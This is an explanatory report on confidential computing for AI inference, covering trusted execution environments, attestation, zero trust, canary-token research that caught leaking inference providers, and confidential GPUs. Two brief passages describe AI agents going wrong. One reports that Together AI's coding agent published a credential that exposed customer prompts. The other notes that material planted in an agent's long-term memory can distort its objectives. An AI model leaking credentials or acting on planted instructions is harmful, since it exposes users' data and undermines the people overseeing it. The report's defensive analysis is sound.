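# Confidential computing as a basis for trust in AI across data centres, clouds, personal devices and the edge

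## Why AI outside the data centre needs trust rooted in hardware

Confidential computing protects data and code while a processor works on them, so that the people who run the computer can neither read nor alter them. The processor closes off a region of memory from all other software on the machine, and the hardware signs a statement of what is running in that region, which someone elsewhere can check. Intel and AMD build these features into their server processors, and the big cloud companies rent out machines that have them.

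AI has given confidential computing a new use. A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Inference, or running the model on an input to get an output, now happens on rented servers, on phones and at the "edge". Edge equipment, such as cameras, gateways, vehicles and branch servers, sits near where data is produced, outside a guarded data centre. On many of these machines, neither the model's owner nor the data's owner controls physical access or has the administrator's password.

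### The guarded building

Perimeter security means protecting systems by controlling who can enter a building or network, and trusting what is inside. For example, a bank with its own data centre posts guards at the doors and employs administrators whom it has vetted and can dismiss. A firewall separates its internal network from the internet, and computers inside the firewall are allowed to do far more than those outside.

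The arrangement has a weakness even where all of this holds. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out that attackers who get through the perimeter can move unhindered from one internal machine to the next. They add that a firewall does little to protect anything outside it, such as remote workers, cloud services and edge devices.

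Encryption fills only part of the gap. Organisations routinely encrypt data on disk ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"), but a processor cannot compute on data under ordinary encryption. An inference server therefore decrypts the model's weights and keeps them in memory for as long as the service runs. It also decrypts each prompt, because the model needs the text. In its 2022 report on hardware-enabled security, NIST says that other workloads on the same hardware, or a compromised cloud administrator, may be able to access whatever is in memory. The decryption keys are usually in that memory too, so a thief who gets a badly protected copy of a running virtual machine can extract them and decrypt the disk.

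Whoever controls the machine can change what is on it as well as read it. Attackers with access to the infrastructure under an AI system may not need to poison its training data, because they can alter how the system interprets the data, according to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary of official advice by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by Bursell, the director of the industry's consortium for the technology, lists where this can happen: the data sets, the model in training, the model on its way into service, the running model, the user's question, and the answer on its way back. The last two are easy to overlook, but a user has no way to tell a doctored answer from a real one.

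### Four places where a model can run

How much of the perimeter remains depends on where the machine is. In the table, "host" means the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) and the administrators of a machine that runs someone else's workload.

| Location | Physical control | Administration | What is exposed | Perimeter assumption that fails |
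|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | The owner of the model or data | The owner's staff | Prompts, weights and the integrity of outputs, to insiders and to intruders already on the network | Whatever is inside the network deserves trust |
| Rented cloud | The cloud provider | The provider runs the host; the customer runs only its own virtual machine | Prompts and weights in memory, and the integrity of outputs, to the host | The administrators are known to the owner and answer to it |
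| End-user device | The user, or whoever has taken the device | The user or an employer, with software from the device's maker | Weights, to the user; prompts and the integrity of outputs, to malicious software | The person in the room is on the owner's side |
| Edge | Whoever can reach the shop floor, roadside or vehicle | An operator or contractor, often from a distance | Weights, sensor data and the integrity of outputs, to anyone with time alone with the device | The building has guards and the network is closed |

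The top row is the mildest case, yet some companies no longer trust even that. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft has moved its token signing, payment processing and licence keys into confidential computing to protect them from its own infrastructure. This is a promotional account of an industry event by the body that promotes the technology, but Microsoft sells cloud services and has little reason to advertise doubts about its own machines unless it takes the threat from insiders seriously.

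The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* attributes the growing interest in the technology to organisations moving processing from their own data centres to the cloud and so losing direct control of their data. Contracts and audits are enough for many customers, but they work by punishing or discovering misuse, and the cloud provider's administrators are still technically able to commit it.

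Running a model on the user's own phone or laptop is about as private as it gets for the user's prompts, since nothing has to leave the device. For the company that trained the model, it is close to the worst arrangement, because every customer then holds the weights. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that ships a model inside its products and must treat the customer as a potential attacker who should not see the model. Perimeter security does not help in this case, because the customer owns the device.

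Edge equipment combines the problems of the other locations. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) contrasts cloud servers in hardened facilities with devices in industrial plants, public spaces and remote installations, where a passer-by may open the case. It adds that the firmware on these devices often goes unpatched for long periods. The theft of a camera may also attract less attention than the theft of a server from a data centre. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who extracts the weights from one captured device can take their time finding inputs that fool the model, and those inputs are likely to fool similar models in devices that nobody has touched.

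### What zero trust settles

Security architects had an answer to the failing network perimeter well before the current wave of AI. In 2004 the Jericho Forum was already publicising the limits of trust based on network location, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name now in use, "zero trust". Under zero trust, a request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a public Wi-Fi network.

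Rose and colleagues, who wrote the US government's reference document on the idea, describe how it works. When someone requests a resource, a policy engine evaluates the person's identity, the device and its software versions, the time of the request, and the device's past behaviour. A policy administrator then opens or refuses the connection. An enforcement point in the path of the traffic applies that decision, monitors the session, and ends it if the decision changes. Each permission lasts for one session, grants the least access the task requires, and does not extend to other resources.

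This removes much of the risk for an AI service. An employee's infected laptop, for example, can no longer reach the stored model weights just because it is connected to the office network. Some notorious failures involved only basic security gaps. In 2021 hackers got into 150,000 live cameras from the security company Verkada, which ran AI at the edge. Oesch and colleagues trace the breach to a lack of strong passwords, encryption and proper network controls. Special hardware in every camera would not by itself have fixed a weak password.

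But an access rule cannot control what happens beyond the point where it is enforced. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers, crew and staff pass through a security checkpoint and then mingle at the gates. Everyone past the checkpoint counts as trusted. They advise making this trusted zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. On a network, the closest it can get is directly in front of the server. Behind it, the model, operating system, hypervisor and administrator's tools share one machine, and no rule about who may connect can stop the hypervisor from reading the memory it manages.

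A second difficulty is that the policy engine usually relies on a program on each device to report whether the device has the right patches and no unapproved software. If an attacker controls the layer beneath that program, the report is unreliable. NIST gives the example of LoJax, malicious software discovered in 2018 that infected the firmware, the code that starts a computer before the operating system loads. It survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and standard virus scanners could not detect it. A zero-trust system checking an infected machine could have received a report showing no problems.

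Official advice therefore combines the two approaches. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the FBI and other agencies issued in May 2025, lists trusted infrastructure as a best practice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, this item covers both zero-trust principles and hardware-based secure enclaves, which are protected regions inside a processor.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory and execution that the rest of the machine's software is meant to be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) says a TEE must provide some level of assurance of three properties: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, cannot add, remove or alter that data, and cannot add, remove or alter the code. TEEs differ from older security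 in who may count as unauthorised: other applications, the host operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure, and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

In a typical design, the processor encrypts everything that the TEE writes to memory and decrypts it only on the chip, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted data. The protection has to come from hardware because each layer of a computer depends on the layers under it for its security. An application cannot protect its data from the operating system, and an operating system cannot protect its data from the hypervisor, so software alone can never protect a workload from whoever runs the machine. With the barrier in the chip, the workload's owner no longer has to trust those layers or the people who run them.

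The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and its size depends on the design. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect all or part of a single application, which keeps the trusted base small but usually requires developers to adapt their programs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization protect a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a trusted execution environment and is shielded from its host. Customers can move existing software into one with fewer changes, but they must then trust an entire guest operating system as well. Arm's TrustZone provides related protection in phones and small devices, and confidential GPUs extend protection to the accelerators that run large models.

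Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting them, so it does not need a trusted chip. But the Confidential Computing Consortium rates it low on computing speed and rates hardware TEEs medium to high. Homomorphic encryption on its own also does not show that the machine performed the right operations. The Consortium's members sell TEEs, but its comparison explains why companies that want to protect models in use have mostly turned to hardware.

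The consortium aims only to make an attack by the platform's operator no longer "economically or logically viable". Its scope includes simple physical attacks but excludes long, invasive work on the chip. Other descriptions are bolder. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of an AI security guide, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. RAND adds no evidence for it.

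### Measurement and attestation

A TEE is of little use to a distant owner who cannot tell whether it is there. Bursell gave his audience the example of asking a man named Phil to run a workload in a TEE because he does not trust Phil with it. If Phil replies that he has done so, Bursell has no more reason to trust the reply than to trust Phil with the workload, so the evidence has to come from something Phil cannot control.

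The root of trust is the hardware component, usually holding a key fixed at manufacture, on which all later checks depend. Starting from it, the machine records measurements of the software and settings loaded at start-up. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the whole content that changes if even one character does. Code in the chip's read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system before handing over control to it. That program measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can measure the application in turn. A tampered component cannot falsify its own measurement, because the previous layer takes that measurement before the component runs.

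In attestation, hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it has loaded, and a remote party checks that statement. Birkholz and colleagues name the roles involved. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier compares the evidence with values known to be good, and the relying party acts on the verdict. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. The owner enforces the check by releasing a decryption key only after an attestation has passed.

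### Sending a model to a machine that nobody vouches for

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a server in someone else's building. The exchange below follows the model-protection example of Birkholz and colleagues, and takes the challenge from the consortium's description and the method of wrapping secrets from the NIST report.

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a key *K* and sends the encrypted file to the remote machine. The host can copy the file as often as it likes and learns nothing from it but its size.
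2. The machine starts the inference program inside a TEE, and the hardware computes its measurement, *M*. Inside the TEE the program creates a pair of keys: a public key *P*, with which anyone can lock a message, and a private key *S*, which alone can unlock it. *S* never leaves the TEE.
3. The owner's verifier picks an unpredictable random number *N*, which it will use only once, and sends it to the machine as a challenge.
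4. The hardware puts *M*, *N*, a hash of *P* and the version of its own firmware into one statement, and signs the statement with its attestation key. The machine sends this back together with *P* and the manufacturer's certificate for the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid, and that *N* is the number it has just sent. It checks that *P* matches the hash, that *M* equals the value the owner computed when building the approved program, and that the firmware version has no known flaw.
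6. If everything matches, the owner locks *K* with *P* and sends the result. Only the program in the TEE can unlock it. The program recovers *K*, decrypts the weights in protected memory, and begins to answer prompts.

Each item in the signed statement blocks a particular fraud. Without *N*, the host could record a good statement, swap the software, and then replay the old statement. Without *M*, a genuine chip running a program the host wrote would pass. The hash of *P* prevents the host from forwarding a genuine statement with its own public key attached, which would lead the owner to encrypt *K* for the host instead of for the TEE. The firmware version matters because researchers keep finding flaws in these products, and a chip with an old flaw still produces valid signatures.

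The owner can have a separate verifier check the machine's evidence. In Birkholz and colleagues' background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the owner, who forwards it to the verifier and waits for the verdict. In their passport model, the machine first obtains a signed verdict from the verifier and then shows it to whoever asks. In both models, the machine gets no key if the verifier cannot be reached. This is rarely a problem in a data centre, but Sen and Dasgupta describe edge devices' network links as unstable, so a designer has to decide whether a vehicle with no signal may go on using its model.

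The owner still has to trust the manufacturer whose keys back the signature, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. The signature is reliable only if the manufacturer handled its keys properly in the factory and nobody has since extracted one from a chip, because anyone who obtains an attestation key can forge evidence for a TEE that does not exist. Birkholz and colleagues also concede that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably accept a device on its owner's premises and reject an identical one elsewhere. Security therefore still depends partly on where the device is, even though the technology's selling point is that the premises no longer matter.

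### What a valid attestation leaves open

A matching measurement shows that a program is the one its owner approved, but not that the owner was right to approve it. A program that writes every prompt to an unprotected log will pass the check if its measurement is on the approved list. Oesch and colleagues note that approved software may itself be malicious, and that attestation cannot cover untested inputs or guarantee future behaviour. The Confidential Computing Consortium reports that Matt Wilson of Amazon made a related objection at the industry's 2026 summit. He argued that software ultimately implements all attestation, so customers should ask for rigorous proof that the software is sound rather than treat hardware as sufficient on its own.

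A further problem is that a hash of a model's weights does not show how the model will act. A model whose weights nobody has stolen or altered can still misread a doctored image or contain a backdoor from training. The problem is greater with AI agents, which take actions and keep a memory from one task to the next. Raghu Yeluri of Intel, which itself sells attestation, told the same summit that proving the same code ran is no longer sufficient, because an agent can run exactly the right code while something it has read distorts its objectives, and an attacker may plant such material in its long-term memory to take effect later.

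Bursell proposes extending the evidence back to training, by running it inside a TEE and embedding the resulting certificate in the inference system. A user could then trace an answer to the data sets behind the model. This would detect a substituted data set, but not one that was wrong from the start.

The statement also describes the machine only at the moment of signing. Its state can change a second later, so some systems repeat the exchange. A TEE also cannot guarantee that a service keeps running, because the operator can always shut the machine down. The consortium excludes attacks on availability from its threat model.

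"Attestation" also has a looser meaning in writing about AI. RAND uses it for assurances about a system's performance, fairness, robustness and transparency. A hardware signature over a hash provides none of these assurances, so a buyer who hears that a system is "attested" should ask what was signed.

### Intel's case for "AI everywhere"

Intel makes the fullest commercial argument for extending confidential computing beyond the data centre, in a white paper on the "AI everywhere" world. The company argues that static defences and perimeter controls are no longer enough when AI runs across billions of devices and cloud platforms. Small models can run entirely on an Intel processor inside a TEE. For models that need a GPU, Intel is introducing a protected link called TDX Connect. Until it is available, a software workaround serves the same purpose but is slower. At the edge, Intel intends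 attestation to provide the device checks that zero trust requires.

The argument is strongest on theft from memory, which TEEs are built to prevent. For other attacks, Intel credits the hardware with protection that other measures would provide. Against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, Intel proposes that a module inside the TEE restrict and slow down suspicious queries. The restrictions would be the defence, and the TEE would only ensure that nobody had removed them. Against poisoned training data, Intel points to training on verifiably unmodified inputs, but a bad supplier can provide data that was false from the start.

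Intel's boldest claim about protecting models from theft is that an enclave raises security to a level "approaching the assurance levels of secured data center environments", even on industrial sensors, phones and medical equipment, where a company has little say over who handles or administers the machine. Its white paper gives no test or measurement to support this, and the legal notice states that no product can be absolutely secure.

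The way a TEE works makes half of the claim plausible. It takes over much of what administrative control used to do, because who has a machine's password matters less if that person cannot read its memory. Physical control is harder to replace. The consortium's threat model excludes sophisticated attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, and a phone's owner or a camera thief has long access. Sen and Dasgupta observe that many of the smallest devices also lack full enclave support, so some of the industrial sensors in Intel's example may be unable to attest. How close "approaching" comes needs to be tested on actual deployments, from racks of confidential GPUs to pole-mounted cameras.

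## Inference providers that promised not to keep data

Many companies that rent AI in the cloud have no hardware evidence of what happens to their prompts. They rely on a contract, and for sensitive work they look for one with zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. The promise does not cover what an intruder does while a prompt is decrypted in the provider's memory, and it does not bind companies that never signed it.

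### From one request to several companies

OpenRouter takes a developer's request for a particular model and passes it to one of the providers that host that model. According to Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, developers can ask for the cheapest, fastest or best provider, and OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models at more than 80 providers. Developers write one piece of code and don't have to deal with each provider, but a company they don't know may run the machine that processes their prompts.

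Customers can turn on ZDR for a whole account or for a single request, and OpenRouter then uses only providers that it lists as not storing data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains that opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only keep them. A separate setting can exclude providers that may store data, but it allows them by default. All of these settings select providers by what they promise, without changing what the providers' software does. OpenRouter's privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Privacy Policy*, disclaims control of and responsibility for how models handle a customer's inputs.

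The chosen provider may also forward the request to another company. Every company that handles the request sees the entire prompt and response, but the privacy setting binds only the first.

### Two million baited prompts

A canary token is planted data that signals when someone uses it. Companies leave them where only an intruder would look. For example, Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that they revealed an attacker's trail after a flawed GitHub workflow exposed some of the company's credentials.

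From July to November, HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing canaries, which are fake secrets such as a password, a web link, or a key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the team sent each secret only once, in one prompt to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems on which anyone would try it. A single login attempt therefore identified the request that had leaked.

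Attackers broke into at least three providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detail on the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to the provider, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived. Within hours the thief was testing keys, looking for more credentials and trying to create new users. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero data retention (ZDR) flag.

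Other leaks happened without a break-in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, and some sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. One of them, on a home broadband line in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One stolen key had reached the marketplace through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

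Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". Prompts sent to US companies that resell the lab's models led to the same visits, so choosing an American host did not prevent them.

### What a used canary proves

The secret existed in only one prompt, so its use is strong evidence that a person or program outside the agreed path had read at least that part of the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the prompt had been retained. The thief in late October was copying live traffic, and as Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." That provider's customers would have lost just as much even if it had deleted every request on schedule.

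Delay is better evidence that someone kept the data. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request. In another case, someone posted a link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so somebody had stored at least part of a customer's request for more than three weeks. The Hacker News reports the conclusion that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a log containing only links would also have supplied the missing characters.

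An unused canary is weak evidence that a provider wasn't breached, because a thief who reads a merger plan and ignores the password next to it sets off no alarm. Three breaches is therefore a minimum. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos's inference that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the bait. This is hard to doubt for the October windows, when the thief took everything Dragos sent. Nobody has published a count of the customers affected.

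Rašić argues that there was no security breach, and that the system worked as designed until some providers broke their promises. This is true of the resellers but not of the three providers that attackers had broken into. A stricter contract might deter a dishonest provider, but it would not stop an attacker.

### OpenRouter's response and the providers' explanations

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The 125 are not all proven leaks, because some belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. The company found no breach of its own systems and notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's tests to run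 continuously, checking where providers forward requests, and requiring validation before it restores any endpoint.

By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, points out that neither company has said whether they are the three that attackers breached. Several providers have given their own accounts, which Cornelißen and the anoni.net community summarise:

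| Provider | Cause, by its own account | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples | Requests to three models, mostly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over an inference server that was in service without its full hardening | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
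| Novita | A routing fault sent more requests than intended to MiniMax's own service | Some requests to MiniMax models, with no dates given |
| MiniMax | A security monitor copied links out of forwarded requests, logged them and opened some | Forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR |

Hardly any of this involved a decision to break a promise. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI had collected its samples, including five of Dragos's decoys, with authorisation, for testing. MiniMax's monitor was a security measure. The company says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from its opening of the links. It has deleted the recorded links and disabled the monitor on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. In each case, software handled prompts in a way that customers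 did not expect and could not have discovered by reading the contract.

Using a single provider does not solve this. Notion, which makes workplace software, had a ZDR contract with the inference company Fireworks AI. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) says Notion disclosed that Fireworks had kept data anyway. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks then exposed some Notion AI chats. Dragos still recommends buying directly from the company that runs the model, or at least choosing the upstream provider by hand, because fewer companies then see the prompt. This is sensible advice, but the customer still relies on the provider's promise not to keep data.

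### Cohere's Model Vault

The Canadian AI company Cohere sells Model Vault, a single-tenant service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. On 16 September 2026 Cohere added confidential computing to it at no extra charge. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the model runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, together with Nvidia GPUs in their confidential mode. The customer's request stays encrypted until it reaches that virtual machine, where the protected hardware decrypts it only for processing. The response goes back encrypted so that only the customer's keys can open it. Cohere says that neither its staff nor the cloud provider can read anything in between.

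This design would have stopped several of the leaks that Dragos found. A reseller that logged an encrypted request could not read it. The thief who copied traffic at the entry point in October would have collected unreadable data if that entry point lay outside the protected environment. Novita's routing fault would have sent requests to a company that lacked the key to decrypt them. These protections depend on the customer's software checking the attestation before it encrypts anything.

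Cohere returns an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies with every inference, according to Manoj Govindassamy, its director of serving inference. Cohere registers the expected values with Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service, so that Intel can confirm at start-up that the virtual machine matches the approved configuration. Customers can also check policies themselves with open-source tools. Kerner notes that it is not entirely clear whether verification happens once at start-up or again for each request. If it happens only at start-up, the report with each answer would repeat an old result and be less useful.

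### Approved code can still leak

Govindassamy's assurance that nobody can see customer data combines two claims. The hardware supports the first, that outsiders cannot read the protected memory. The second is that the software inside does not send prompts out, but the attestation report only identifies that software. Intel compares that identity with values that Cohere itself approved, so a build containing something like MiniMax's link monitor could pass every check.

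For this reason Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack, the software that receives requests and runs the model, though it had not done so at launch. Independent auditors could then look for code that logs, exports or leaks data. Publication alone would not be enough. An auditor has to find no way for prompts to get out, and then show that the published source produces exactly the measurement in the attestation report. Otherwise the program in service may not be the one that was audited. Each update changes the measurement, so someone has to review the changes and approve the new value.

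Published code can also contain flaws that nobody has noticed. NEAR AI, which sells inference in trusted execution environments, ran its models on SGLang, an open-source inference engine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests there as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. A measurement taken at start-up would not have exposed the intruder.

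Phala's case is similar. Kang reports that an attacker could read requests even though the TEE hardware was working as designed. If the measurements covered the software that lacked hardening, a customer who compared them could in principle have refused to send a prompt. But a customer who reaches a provider through a router may leave that comparison to others.

The checks are often incomplete. Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the service was running the wrong model, or without evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference. Customers could therefore see a successful check without knowing which computation had produced the answer.

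Kang proposes mathematical proof as a remedy because a proof covers every execution within its assumptions, including rare paths through the code that an audit can miss. His group's Bastion proves that a compiled version of llama2.c, a small inference program, cannot create, change or delete files and can write only to one private channel. This rules out a hidden log file, but whatever reads from the channel also needs checking. A second system, Verity, addresses a leak that can occur without logging. A model stores intermediate results in a cache while it generates text, and if the software reuses that memory improperly, remnants of one customer's medical question could affect the next customer's answer. Verity proves that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model.

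The proofs so far cover small systems. Verity works with Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion weights, and Bastion works with models that have an architecture like that of Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion. Commercial services run much larger models on engines that serve many customers at once and change often. Until proofs cover such software, customers of an attested service will depend on auditors to read the code and on the provider to give them access.

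## A data-centre server with confidential GPUs

Services like Cohere's Model Vault run on servers with two kinds of protected chip. An Intel or AMD processor runs the confidential virtual machine, and one or more Nvidia GPUs do nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Each chip has its own memory and attestation, but the host can monitor the wiring between them. A prompt crosses that wiring to reach the model, and each piece of the answer crosses it on the way back.

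The research prototype in *OpenPcc* (2026) is a useful example of how a server processes a prompt, because the paper describes each stage and gives timings for most of them. The prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 GPU attached to an Intel server processor. The hardware is commercially available.

### The virtual machine

The hypervisor still allocates memory to a confidential virtual machine and controls when it runs, but the processor encrypts whatever the machine stores in that memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key for this encryption. On the CPU side of the server, the prompt is readable only inside the processor chip.

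Encryption alone does not stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor could overwrite a page it cannot read, or replace it with another, and the virtual machine would keep running with the wrong data. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) put a small Intel-signed program between the hypervisor and the protected machines to control changes to their memory map. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a separate security processor and a table, which the earlier SEV lacked, that records which virtual machine owns each page. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nvidia's design paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), accepts plain SEV as a minimum but recommends SEV-SNP because of attacks on memory integrity.

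Both designs have had flaws. Gu and colleagues cite several published attacks on each, and researchers have also attacked both with interposers on the memory bus.

Both designs also keep devices out of the virtual machine's private memory. This causes little trouble for a network card, which can pass on encrypted data without decrypting them. But a GPU has to compute on the prompt, so it needs the means to decrypt it, and the virtual machine must first verify that the GPU is genuine.

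### Admitting the GPU

When an H100 starts in confidential mode, security processors on the chip check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. A firewall then blocks the routes the host would normally use to reach the GPU's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host and reading the whole 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Nvidia has not published what these locations are for.

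Next, the GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a public number and combines the one it receives with its own private number. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper who saw the public numbers cannot work out. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from the secret, with separate keys for commands, for error reports and for data travelling in each direction.

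The virtual machine now has a private channel, but the exchange that set it up would have worked just as well with a fake GPU. To make genuine GPUs identifiable, Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each one at the factory and issues a certificate for it. At start-up the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and the measurements of its firmware, and uses this key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records.

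A verifier in the virtual machine follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, fetches the reference values for the driver and firmware versions in use, and compares them with the report.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs, which run on Nvidia GPUs, may start only after this attestation succeeds. In practice, a setting called the GPU-ready bit controls whether they can start. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), users can also set this bit by hand, so a careless operator could run a service without the check. Customers should therefore ask for the GPU's evidence rather than assume someone has already checked it.

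The check is also one-way. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the virtual machine verifies the GPU, but the GPU does not request evidence about the processor, so the customer has to verify the processor.

### One verdict for two chips

The OpenPcc prototype lets the customer check the Intel processor and the GPU at once. Its inference program collects a signed report from each chip and sends both reports, with the program's public key, to Intel's Trust Authority. If both reports pass its checks, the Trust Authority returns a single signed verdict that covers both chips and is tied to that key.

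Before encrypting anything, the customer's software checks Intel's signature and the public key, and compares the verdict with the customer's policy. For example, debugging must be off on both chips, and the GPU's measurements must match Nvidia's reference values.

The software then derives a session key, encrypts the prompt and sends it through a gateway. The gateway can read the destination server's address but not the prompt.

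The prototype's policy is too loose for a commercial service. It accepts processors whose firmware Intel rates as "OutOfDate", so machines with known flaws can pass. The client's checks include the hash of the virtual machine's firmware, but checking only that hash would miss a tampered inference program loaded later.

The link between the two chips also depends on software, because the program in the virtual machine collects the GPU's report. A malicious program could present a report from a GPU it isn't using. This resembles one of the failures Kang's group found in its audit.

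The model's owner relies on the same kind of evidence before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Nvidia assigns this job to a service called a key broker. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

### Across the link

The virtual machine has now decrypted the prompt and must send it to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, the data go through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all reach. The driver encrypts the data and writes them to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then reads them, decrypts them and writes them to a protected region of the GPU's own memory. Output returns the same way, one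 token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The host can tamper with the buffer, but the GPU will detect it. Every message carries an authentication tag, a short code computed from the key and the encrypted data, and changing a single bit makes the tag wrong. Both ends also keep a count of messages and use it in the encryption. If the host replays an old message, the GPU's count is already higher than the one used to encrypt that message, so the GPU rejects it.

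The host can still learn something from the traffic. When Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor, they found the contents encrypted but most of the metadata readable. An attacker could see which calls were in progress, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by altering the pointers. An attacker could also get some idea of the size of larger transfers from how long they took. None of this reveals the text of a prompt. The researchers could not draw conclusions about the path that CUDA programs themselves use, because Nvidia keeps that software closed.

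Bounce buffers slow transfers because each one requires an extra copy and encryption in software. Two newer standards remove the need for these buffers. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine give a verified device direct read and write access to its private memory. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the PCIe link in hardware. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can use both, but only if the processor and any switch between it and the GPU support them too. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested in June.

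### Which GPU memory is encrypted

Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in the same package as the GPU chip. Published accounts disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts this memory. *OpenPcc* says it does on the H100. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100's security in much more detail, say that code and data must be unencrypted in its memory while the GPU works. They say the firewall protects the HBM by controlling who can read it.

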